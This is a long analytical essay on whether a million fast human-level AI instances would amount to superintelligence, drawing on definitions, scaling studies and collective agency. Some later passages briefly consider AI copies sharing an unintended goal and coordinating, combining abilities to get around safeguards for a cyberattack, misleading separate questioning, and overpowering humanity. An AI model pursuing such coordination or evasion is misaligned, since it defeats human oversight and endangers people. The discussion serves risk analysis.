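*V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments have more weight. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 30. An agent that does extremely well at a single complicated game but very badly at everything else gets a very low score.

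Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there is no general way to find the shortest program. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and plans accordingly. AIXI is also uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues explain that programs can approximate it, but the computation that simple brute-force versions need grows very rapidly as their intelligence steadily increases.

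Making the same choices ten times as fast would not raise an agent's score on this measure, because the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits as long as the agent needs. Legg and Hutter do think that an intelligent agent should learn quickly, since an unintelligent one could eventually solve a problem by trying a vast number of solutions. But they measure how quickly it learns in turns, not seconds, so an agent that succeeds on its third attempt does better than one that needs three million, even if the second finishes sooner.

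Speed and quality are hard to separate in practice, and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, sees no clear boundary between speed and intelligence. He considers a virtual world in which everything speeds up equally, and asks whether its inhabitants would notice any change. If only one agent speeds up, it has more time to think between events and can make better decisions, so its extra speed shows up as extra intelligence. But two players who have perfectly mastered a game such as chess can differ only in how quickly they move.

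Some tests can still separate them:

| Test | The same mind, ten times faster | A better mind at the original speed |
|---|---|---|
| An answer is due in an hour | Has an advantage, with ten subjective hours to think | Has an advantage |
| Everyone gets the same number of thinking steps | No advantage | Has an advantage |
| Everyone gets only a few observations or attempts | Can think longer about each one | Can learn more from each one with the same amount of thought |
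| The original mind already performs perfectly | Finishes sooner | No advantage |

The second test is the cleanest, though it is hard to say what counts as one step of human thought.

Averaging over every computable task can also produce strange results. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that modern AI may already be smarter than any human by this measure, because each person can learn only a few fields and cannot emulate some of the algorithms that computers run. Nobody can check this, and most of the tasks would interest no one. Genewein and colleagues mention that one could count only tasks people care about now or might care about in future. The tasks relevant to the risk argument are those that bring power, such as hacking and military strategy.

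### Chess, Go and evidence of a gap above humans

Bostrom's examples of narrow superhuman ability, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, include calculators, chess programs and bats, which interpret sonar better than people do. None of these is general enough to be a superintelligence, but chess and Go can show what a difference in quality would look like, and how easily one could mistake a gap in speed for a gap in quality.

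In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview by the Dutch research organisation TNO, Deutsch says that a chess computer considers billions of possibilities, while a human considers a few hundred and can explain the move. On this description, the computer wins by doing more work. However, Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails even in chess. Progress has come from programs that are better at judging which moves deserve attention. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program, while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second, so the two machines differed in quality. AlphaZero still examined tens of thousands of positions per second, so it surpassed humans through both better judgement and more work.

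A fairer test would limit the program to a few hundred positions per move and give the human as much time as they wanted. If the program still won, speed could not explain the win. The result would depend on how much skill a player gains from extra thinking time, which researchers have measured in several games.

Go also shows the difference between finding an idea and understanding it. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best players, professionals studied its games and adopted some moves they had considered mistakes. They could understand these moves after seeing them work, whereas a dog cannot understand algebra even when shown examples.

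An answer that people can't understand doesn't always come from better thinking. Computers have worked out perfect play for all chess positions with up to seven pieces, and some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves. Grandmasters can make little sense of these wins, but the computers found them by a simple, exhaustive method, starting from checkmate and working backwards through every position.

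Several findings would be good evidence of a general quality gap above humans:

- An AI solves problems that the best people cannot, using no more thinking steps or observations than they had.
- Its advantage grows as problems get harder. Extra speed shortens every task by the same factor, but a better method can save far more on large problems. For example, finding duplicates in a list of a billion names takes about 500 million billion comparisons if a program compares every pair, but only about 30 billion if it sorts the list first.
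- Large, well-organised groups of experts with plenty of time and the same tools still fail where it succeeds.
- All this happens in many unrelated fields.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is not yet evidence of this kind. The agents started from a human strategy, and they could easily have put as much work into the problem as people had.

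## Whether time and numbers can buy quality

No one can tell from a finished answer alone whether it came from a better mind or from an ordinary mind's ten-thousandth attempt. Whether enough attempts, or enough time on one attempt, can compensate for lower ability depends mostly on whether the ordinary mind ever gets the answer right and whether anyone can recognize when it has.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

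Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of including a success, and 30,000 have about a 95% chance. The standard population could make a million attempts side by side and would almost certainly succeed. But if *p* is zero, the chance stays at zero regardless of the number of attempts.

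An average value of *p* over many problems can be misleading. An average of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every problem has that chance of being solved on each attempt, or that one problem in a hundred has a 1% chance and the other 99 are impossible. Ten thousand attempts at each problem would solve about 63% of them in the first case but only 1% in the second.

The chance of success also falls quickly as solutions get longer. If a solution needs ten correct steps in a row, and each has a one in ten chance, only one attempt in ten billion gets them all right. If someone can check each step before going on to the next, each step takes ten tries on average, and the whole solution takes about a hundred tries. A way of checking partial progress can therefore help far more than extra workers.

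Many tasks have better and worse answers instead of right and wrong ones. The table's second column shows how many standard deviations the best of *N* attempts lies above the average attempt if their quality follows a normal distribution. The third column shows the result when an unreliable judge chooses.

| Attempts | Best attempt | Attempt that a weak judge picks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
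| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

The first hundred attempts gain 2.5 standard deviations, and going from 10,000 to a million gains only one more. Suppose a much better mind routinely produced work ten standard deviations above the human average. A human-level mind would need about 10<sup>23</sup> attempts to match that work once by luck. If each attempt took one subjective day, the standard population would need about 36 trillion years.

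That figure depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution, in which extreme results are very rare. If ideas ten times as good were only a hundred times as rare, the best of a million would typically be a hundred times as good as the best of a hundred. Nobody knows which pattern fits scientific ideas or military plans, and the answer probably differs between fields.

### Picking the winner

All of these gains require a verifier, meaning any procedure that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a proof checker or a test suite. Without a verifier, a population that makes a million attempts and picks one at random does no better than a single instance.

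An unreliable judge recovers only part of the gain. The weak judge's scores in the table correlate at 0.3 with true quality, so the attempt it picks is on average 0.3 times as far above the mean as the best attempt. Picking from a million attempts with this judge gives a slightly worse result on average than picking from ten with a perfect judge.

When right answers are rare, even a good judge may accept mostly wrong ones. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is right, and the judge accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept about one right answer and 100 wrong ones, so about 99% of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

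Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured these effects on models that are now old. They had models try each problem up to 10,000 times and recorded coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of a small Google model, Gemma-2B, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The formula gives 86% if all the problems are equally hard for the model, so most of them must have been much harder than the average suggested.

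Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of these programming problems even after 10,000 attempts at each. So a number of attempts that helps one model a lot can do nothing for another. Pythia's *p* may not have been exactly zero, because 10,000 attempts at a problem with a success rate of 3 in 10,000 would all fail about 5% of the time.

The same study found larger gains in repairing real software, where a project's own tests could check each repair. One of DeepSeek's models fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, more than the 43% that the best system of the time fixed with one attempt. To someone who saw only the repairs that passed the tests, DeepSeek's model would have seemed the better programmer.

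The results were very different on mathematics problems where the model couldn't check its answers. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems that Meta's Llama-3-8B solved at least once from 82.9% to 98.44%. To choose an answer without looking at the solutions, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common one, which misses a correct answer that is rare, and using another model to score the answers. The accuracy of their best method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, so even with 10,000 attempts it failed to choose a correct answer for more than half of the problems the model had solved.

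Tests are imperfect verifiers too. In the same study, 11.3% of the software problems had tests that could give different results for the same repair. For 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct. Tests can also accept wrong answers, and a population that makes more attempts is more likely to produce one that passes.

The best evidence that numbers can replace quality comes from Brown and colleagues. They noticed that within a family of models, a weaker model could match a stronger one's coverage by making roughly a fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts, whether the target coverage was low or high.

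### More reliable or more able

Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. This could teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it could just make it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

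*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when both were given 128 attempts at each. In another experiment, training raised the success rate of a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Training seems to have made the models favor approaches that usually worked over unusual ones that occasionally solved a hard problem.

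A model can also reach the right number through bad reasoning, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. For most of these problems, the original models had produced at least one valid solution.

If the finding holds generally, some of what looks like a better mind is the old model succeeding reliably where it used to succeed rarely, and a large enough population of the old model could have matched it on checkable problems. However, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one beat its original version at every number of attempts they plotted. A real difference in quality should produce this kind of advantage, which extra attempts do not remove.

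Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the usual training has trouble with the hardest problems. A common method scores each attempt by comparing its reward with the average for its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of training therefore needs an occasional success, just as repeated attempts do.

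Cai and colleagues got around this by showing models a teacher's solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the edge of their ability, then returning to reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. A model's limits are evidently easier to move than Yue's results might suggest, but some of the missing ability came from the teacher's solutions, so the result doesn't show that practice alone would have been enough.

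Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did extend what models could solve. Yue and colleagues suspected that better exploration, or practice on tasks with many steps, might change their result. Both teams used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the question remains open for those.

### What thinking time is worth in games

Board games have a perfect verifier, because the rules decide who has won, and researchers can vary how long a program searches without changing anything else. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 neural networks with different amounts of computation, then varied how many future positions they examined before each move. A network with ten times as much training needed only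 about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well.

This trade-off held only over a limited range. Each network got stronger with more search until its strength levelled off, and a poorly trained network levelled off at a lower strength than a well-trained one.

Jones also found that a program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. The odds would be the same in a lottery where two players draw random numbers, one draws twice as many as the other, and the highest number wins. The player who draws more holds two thirds of the numbers, and so has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. Jones suggested that playing Hex well might come down to having a larger pool of strategies to pick from, though he said the match could be a coincidence. If he is right, some of what we call quality consists of attempts the program made earlier, during training.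 *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength also rises smoothly with training computation in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

Chess allows a rough comparison with people. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score about ten times the opponent's. A common rule of thumb is that a chess program gains 50 to 70 points each time its thinking time doubles, and less as it gets stronger. The best programs are rated around 3,600 and the best humans about 2,850, but this gap of 750 points is only approximate because the two rating lists are not directly comparable.

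If a grandmaster gained 60 points per doubling of thinking time, as a program might, closing the gap would take 12.5 doublings, or about 6,000 times as long. A three-minute move would take 12 days. At 30 points per doubling, closing the gap would take 25 doublings, and the same move would take about 190 years. The standard population's tenfold speed amounts to 3.3 doublings, or 200 points at 60 points each. That would be a large advantage over an equal but would leave the grandmaster far behind the program.

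Even these estimates assume that the gains never stop. If a human player's strength levels off as the Hex networks' did, no realistic amount of time would be enough. Chess is finite, so someone with unlimited time and paper could work out perfect play by following every possible line, but this would take longer than the universe will last. Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, would be the natural place to look for evidence, but most serious players now consult programs.

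### What extra spending buys from current models

Language models also improve when they can use more tokens on a task, but the gains vary widely. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the token limits for up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. Most of the team work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

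- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million added about 12 percentage points. The study used only 12 of these problems, so the figure is imprecise.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 tokens to five million also added about 12 points.
- On a set of difficult programming tasks, nearly doubling an already large limit of 16 million tokens added only 0.3 points.
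- On HealthBench, where graders mark medical advice against criteria written by doctors, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to ten million also added only 0.3 points.

The researchers also let models submit more than one answer, with and without telling them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the lower figure is generous, because it gives credit if any submitted answer was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

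More time also helps capable models more than weak ones, so time and quality are partly complements. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to 14. In work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as most tests allow, and solved some tasks for the first time.

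Some of these extra tokens simply let a model work for longer. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A model that stops after a million tokens has not had time to carry out the attack, and giving it enough time reveals an ability it already had.

Language models seem to trade training for thinking at about the same rate as in Hex. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared published scores on a test of difficult science questions. To reach 70%, models trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with ten times as much needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, although the paper gives about 25. The models also differed in age and design, so training may not explain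 the whole difference. In every period the paper covered, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens.

People seem to level off much later. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, examined a chart from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. For human engineers, eight times the money paid for a task about eight times as long. The AI models of 2025 started out far cheaper, but extra spending eventually did almost nothing for them. For an hour's worth of human work, xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents at its most efficient and $13 where it began to level off. There was then some budget above which a person was the better buy, and no amount of extra computation for the same model would change that. (The human line is straight largely by construction, because METR measures tasks by how long they take people.)

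This matters for the standard population because its members are as able as the best humans, who can work productively on one problem for years. If the members can do the same, they will gain more from extra time than current models do, and we would underestimate what the population could achieve if we judged it by where current models plateau.

### Which tasks reward time and numbers

From the outside, whether the population looks like a better mind depends on the task.

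| Type of task | Examples | What speed adds | What numbers add | How the population looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable and divisible | Finding security flaws, searching for counterexamples | Sooner results | Many more chances to succeed | Like a better mind |
| Checkable but serial | Developing a long theory, carrying out a long attack | Years of thought in months | Little after the first few approaches | Like an excellent human mind with much more time |
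| Hard to check | Strategy, research taste, judging people | Better preparation | Little, because nobody can reliably pick the best answer | Like a well-prepared group of human experts |

The population would be most impressive at tasks that can be divided up and whose results can be checked. To find a flaw in a large program, a million instances could each examine a different part, and anyone could confirm a success by running the attack. An outsider would see a series of brilliant discoveries and none of the failures. This works only if a top human's chance of succeeding on a given attempt is not too small. If the chance is one in a million, a million attempts will produce at least one success about 63% of the time. If it is one in a trillion, even a year of daily attempts by every instance would have less than a 1% chance of producing one.

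On serial tasks, the population's advantage comes mainly from its speed. If the AIs took three years to develop a theory that would take a human thirty, people might call that superhuman, but someone counting the AIs' subjective years would see the work of a very good human career. Having many AIs can help because they can explore several routes at each stage, if they can tell early which routes are promising. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project seems to have combined serial work with this kind of parallel exploration.

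A population of human-level AIs is least able to match a better mind on tasks whose results are hard to check. If it drafts a million strategies for a ten-year trade war, it has no proof checker to find the best one. Its own members can judge the strategies, and top-human-level judges are certainly better than chance, but they may share the blind spots of the instances that wrote them. In that case, choosing from more strategies partly selects for the ones the judges most overrate. Research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth years of work, has the same problem because the answer may not be known until those years have passed.

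However, the boundary between these types can move. A judgment about what will persuade a particular head of state is hard to check in advance, and there may be only one chance to try. But a population of AIs trying to persuade the public could show thousands of versions of a message to small groups, measure the response and keep the one that works. The resulting message would seem to show special insight into people, even if the AIs had none. The same approach works in business, where a company can try many prices or designs, but it needs quick feedback and failures that do little harm. A failed attempt to seize power, for example, would probably alert the people it was meant to defeat.

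## Superintelligent compared with whom: a person, an organisation or humanity

Whether the standard population is a superintelligence depends on whether we judge a single instance or all million as one system, and on what we compare it with. People often make these choices without noticing. The answers differ enormously even if we count only the amount of thinking done in a calendar year.

| Compared with | People | One instance does | The whole population does |
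|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 10 times as much | 10 million times as much |
| A large organisation | 30,000 | a 3,000th as much | about 330 times as much |
| The world's full-time researchers | roughly 9 million | a 900,000th as much | slightly more |
| Humanity | about 8 billion | an 800-millionth as much | an 800th as much |

The last row understates how much the AIs could contribute to science and strategy, because most people don't work on either and few are among the best at them. But a system that does an 800th as much thinking as humanity is not obviously superhuman when the comparison is with humanity as a whole.

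### Compared with one person

In an early definition, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) called a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He chose this threshold because designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

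A single instance from the standard population doesn't clearly meet this definition. It would be far better than the best physicist alive at law, medicine and chess, but only equal to her at physics. Good's definition requires it to far surpass her at physics too, so the instance meets it only if doing the same physics ten times as fast counts as far surpassing her.

This may seem too strict, since nobody is the best in the world at physics, law, medicine and chess at once. If we averaged over all fields, one instance would be far ahead of any person. *Human ≠ AGI* makes a similar claim about an AI that combined all the abilities of existing programs, but adds that it might not outperform humanity "seen as a single agent". A top-human-level instance would tie with humanity in every field, because humanity can send its best physicist to the physics test and its best lawyer to the law test.

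In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social ability. A single instance fails this test unless speed makes a mind smarter. The general definition in his 2014 book, which Fitch used to open an interview with him in *Letter from Utopia*, omits "best" and requires an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest. If "humans" means typical humans, a single instance passes easily, because a mind at the level of the top specialists in every field greatly exceeds an ordinary person in nearly all of them.

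Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, grades performance one domain at a time. A system is "strongly superhuman" in a domain if it is better than all humans by a significant margin. It is "weakly superhuman" if it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. A superintelligence must be either strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive domain, since even a perfect player cannot beat a competent human at noughts and crosses.

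If a top-human-level instance played the world chess champion with the same number of thinking steps, it would score half the points on average, so it would not be weakly superhuman. If it instead had the same time on the clock, its tenfold speed might add about 200 Elo points to its rating, by the rule of thumb for chess programs. It would then score about 76% of the points, which is weakly superhuman but arguably not strongly so.

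The definition with the most direct political use comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The call doesn't define the term, but an introductory paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The definition in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is looser because it requires AI to outperform all humans only at "most" cognitive tasks and omits "significantly".

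"All humans" can correctly be read as each human separately or all of them together. If a legislature copied the institute's wording into law, a company running the standard population could argue that no instance thinks better than the best humans, and that the whole population does not outperform eight billion people combined. A regulator could reply that the population outperforms each of those people individually on any task that its instances can divide up.

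### Compared with thirty thousand experts

Some writers set a standard much higher than the ability of any individual. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as producing systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". It would take 800 million instances running at ten times human speed just to match humanity's quantity of thinking.

Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with a group larger than one person but smaller than all of humanity. They say that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances, and they set the bar high enough that they don't have to distinguish individuals from collectives. To qualify, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and must do so in about a tenth of the time or less, on virtually all tasks that matter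 to people. The humans can rely on their best individual or on a group of whatever size works best.

The experts in this comparison have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without a limit like this, they could keep improving their tools, and the standard for superintelligence would keep rising. They could even build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem for them.

If 30,000 experts work for ten years, they supply 300,000 person-years of labour. The standard population supplies about 33 times as much, ten million subjective person-years, in one calendar year. Its members each get ten subjective years of serial thought in that time, the same as the experts. In effect, the test compares a million experts with 30,000, each working for ten years. If the million coordinate as well as the 30,000, they pass the test through quantity alone. They could waste 97% of their labour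 and still do as much useful work as the experts.

Treating the two sides as equal in serial time probably favours the experts. An expert who works 2,000 hours a year puts in 20,000 hours over a decade, while an instance that never stops gets 87,600 subjective hours in its one calendar year, more than four times as long to follow a train of thought.

Passing on quantity is not enough, however, because the definition covers virtually all tasks. Three kinds of task could cause trouble.

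Some tasks require waiting. A five-year clinical trial fits within the experts' decade but not the population's single year. Even a far better mind would have to wait for the patients, so it seems unreasonable to apply the tenfold speed requirement to such tasks.

Other tasks depend on pooled judgement, such as forecasting a war. Suppose the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.01, because the experts differ in education and experience, while the correlation between the errors of any two copies of one model is 0.1. By the earlier formula, the 30,000 experts are worth about 100 independent judgements and the million copies only about ten. Both correlations are invented, but they show how the larger group could do worse.

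A third kind is work that one excellent mind does about as well as any group. If the task is to write a great novel, the human side will choose its best novelist. The AI population has a million equally good novelists and can try many more drafts, but it may not be able to tell which draft is best.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition they think might be much more demanding, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it would make virtually no difference to what it could do. The standard population comes close to meeting this definition if only labour is counted, since 30,000 human experts would add only 0.3% to its person-years. But they might add much more to its judgement, because they would not share the copies' blind spots.

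The same authors think a system that matches human experts across a broad set of tasks, but does not surpass them, would arguably be a weaker kind of superintelligence, somewhere between human-level AI and superintelligence as they define it. Elsewhere they consider millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, and find it hard to argue that this would not amount to superintelligence. These systems are at the level of the median person, so the standard population has more capable members, but its speed is at the low end of what the authors consider.

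| Definition | Compared with | One instance | The whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any one person | Only if speed counts | Yes for work that can be divided, doubtful for the rest |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Only if speed counts | Perhaps, if it is one intellect |
| Bostrom, 2014, general definition | Humans | Yes against typical people, only on speed against the best | Probably, if it is one intellect |
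| Bostrom, 2014, collective form | Any existing thinking system | Does not apply | Probably against a firm, doubtful against all of science |
| Future of Life Institute | "All humans" | Only if speed counts | Probably against each person, doubtful against everyone together |
| Yudkowsky | All humans, in every domain | Probably not | Probably not in every domain |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | Humanity as a whole | No | No, on quantity of thinking |
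| Genewein and colleagues, full superintelligence | Tens of thousands of experts for ten years | No | Yes on quantity, if it coordinates well |
| Genewein and colleagues, weaker form | Human experts | Arguably yes | Arguably yes |

Whether a single AI instance is superintelligent depends mostly on whether speed counts as intelligence. For the population of instances, the answer depends on how well they work together and whether they form a single intellect.

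### Firms, states and science

If a million cooperating minds can be a superintelligence, perhaps the world already contains some. A company can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could do. In 1998, Bostrom argued that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

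The second reason is less decisive than it looks. A company can put an employee on the phone to hold a conversation. Bostrom could answer that the caller is then talking to one person, whose replies are no cleverer for having thousands of colleagues. But that objection should also count against the standard population. Any instance could chat with a caller, and the other 999,999 would add little unless the conversation paused long enough for them to contribute.

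AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* concludes that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to the collective form, since they can do far more than any individual when the work divides into human-sized pieces. Its examples of what they cannot do are a useful test for the standard population:

- No company could write an operating system in one minute. The population would have ten subjective minutes, which adds up to about 19 person-years of labour. That may be enough labour for a simple system, but ten minutes is hardly enough to agree on a design.
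- No group of people could play great chess at one second per move. An instance would have ten subjective seconds, and could play roughly as well as a grandmaster does in a fast game.
- Ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. The population's physicists are as good as Einstein. He took about eight years, so one of them might need about ten months.

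The population does better than a company on the last two tests because it is faster at chess and has better physicists. An excellent human with more time could match either result.

States are a harder case than firms because they do a wider range of things, including running courts, schools, armies and research laboratories. A country of 50 million people also does five times as much thinking in a year as the standard population, though only a small part of it goes into any common project. A medium-sized state therefore has a surprisingly good claim to superintelligence on quantity and breadth. Its claim is weaker on speed, since passing a law can take years, and on the ability of its average member.

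Bostrom's 2014 definition of collective superintelligence excludes today's firms, states and scientific communities for a different reason. It requires a system to vastly outperform any current thinking system, where "current" means the early twenty-first century, and no system can vastly outperform itself. Bostrom accepts that the standard is relative, and says that today's humanity might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago.

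A relative threshold is awkward for anyone who thinks that a certain level of intelligence triggers something special, such as rapid self-improvement. If the level matters, organisations that reach it should show the same effect, whether or not they are called "current". For the risk argument, though, a relative threshold makes sense, because the gap between an AI system and the rest of the world at the time matters more than how the system compares with one person. A large company may be much more capable than any of its customers, but it faces rival companies, courts and governments with similar abilities. An AI system that could easily outwit the people of 2014 would be no great danger in 2100 if everyone else had improved as much.

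### The country of geniuses

Dario Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is probably the best-known description of a population like this. He introduced it in a 2024 essay to describe millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people would. In his January 2026 essay, he asked readers to imagine a literal country of 50 million people who can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

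That comes to 500 million subjective person-years in a calendar year, 50 times as many as the standard population and about a sixteenth of humanity's total. The larger difference is in quality. Amodei's 50 million are all "much more capable" than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, so each of them might meet Good's definition alone. A country of Nobel laureates would be much closer to the standard population. The phrase fits both pictures, so a reader can easily accept the weaker one and then draw conclusions that follow only from the stronger one.

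Such a country has features of both a nation and a single mind. Like a nation's citizens, the instances have separate tasks and memories, and one can finish its work without knowing what another is doing. However, they can share parameters, exchange complete records of their experience and receive the same retraining on the same day. No nation's citizens are that alike, and their families, careers and votes give them reasons to disagree with their government.

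Amodei treats his hypothetical country of AIs as a nation when he counts its people and as a single actor when he considers the threat it poses. He imagines a national security adviser who has to work out what the country intends. Diplomats talk about real countries in the same way, and it often works, although governments contain factions. Thinking of the country as a nation is better for estimating how much work its population can do, but we need to know whether its members act as one to predict what it will try to do.

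### When many agents count as one

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right, with beliefs and goals that differ from those of their members. Genewein and colleagues apply this idea to AI and suggest that a fully automated corporation could be such an agent.

A group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three instances must decide whether to launch a product. They agree that they should launch it only if it is safe and would sell, but they have read different evidence.

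| Member | Is it safe? | Would it sell? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent, because most members think the product is safe, most think it would sell, and most are against launching it. To act on a consistent view, the group has to adopt at least one opinion that most of its members reject. A rule for doing this, such as always voting on the reasons and then accepting the conclusion they imply, gives the group a position of its own. Copies with the same evidence would rarely need such a rule, but a million instances working on different things would have different evidence.

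Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose that a group counts as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. This test does not depend on what goes on inside the members. The group doesn't need a leader, and its members don't need to want the same thing.

The first example is a common two-part design for learning programs. An actor chooses an action *a*, and a critic learns a function *q* that predicts how much reward the action will bring. The actual reward is *r*.

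the actor tries to maximise *q*(*a*), the predicted reward

the critic tries to minimise the error between *q*(*a*) and *r*

Neither part tries to maximise the actual reward. But as the critic's predictions become accurate, the actor's choices become the ones that bring the most reward. Someone who treated the program as a single agent that wants reward would then predict its behaviour correctly. The paper gives precise conditions under which a simple model with one agent faithfully represents a detailed model with several.

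Almost anything counts as a rational agent if we can choose its goal freely. Even a rock is perfectly rational if we say it cares about nothing, because every action is then equally good for it. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore separate out trivial agents, which would behave the same way in any circumstances. They also use their framework to measure how far different voting systems turn a group of voters into one agent, so unity can be a matter of degree.

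By this test, the same million instances could be one agent or many. If a developer rents them to a million customers, the customers' separate instructions already explain what the instances do, so assuming a single goal for the whole population doesn't improve predictions. The assumption does help if the developer puts them all to work on one research programme. It could also help if training had given every copy the same unintended goal, because the copies might then act together with little communication, each doing what it expects the others to do.

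A group can be a single agent without being intelligent, or the reverse. A village chess club that decides where to meet is a simple collective agent. Science solves problems that no individual could, but it has no overall goal that would help anyone predict next year's discoveries. This supports Bostrom's first reason for excluding science, that it is not an intellect. The standard population could fail for the same reason while its members served a million different customers, then qualify a week later, with the same chips and parameters, if they began to work towards a shared goal.

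The risk argument concerns systems that plan in pursuit of goals, so it matters whether a population's goals belong to its members or only to the group. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that several simple AI systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has. They cite work on how a group could combine individually harmless abilities to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. A developer might try to rule this out by questioning each instance separately, but the answers could mislead. In the committee above, two of the three members would say they oppose the launch, but the group would still launch the product if it voted on the reasons.

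## Whether a large human-level population could overpower humanity

A population of AIs could defeat humanity without meeting any definition of superintelligence, just as three burglars of average intelligence can rob a genius. A superintelligence could also lose if someone shut it down early enough. The success premise of the risk argument compares the AIs and whoever helps them with the humans and whatever helps them, and the ability of each mind is only one of the factors that decide which side would win.

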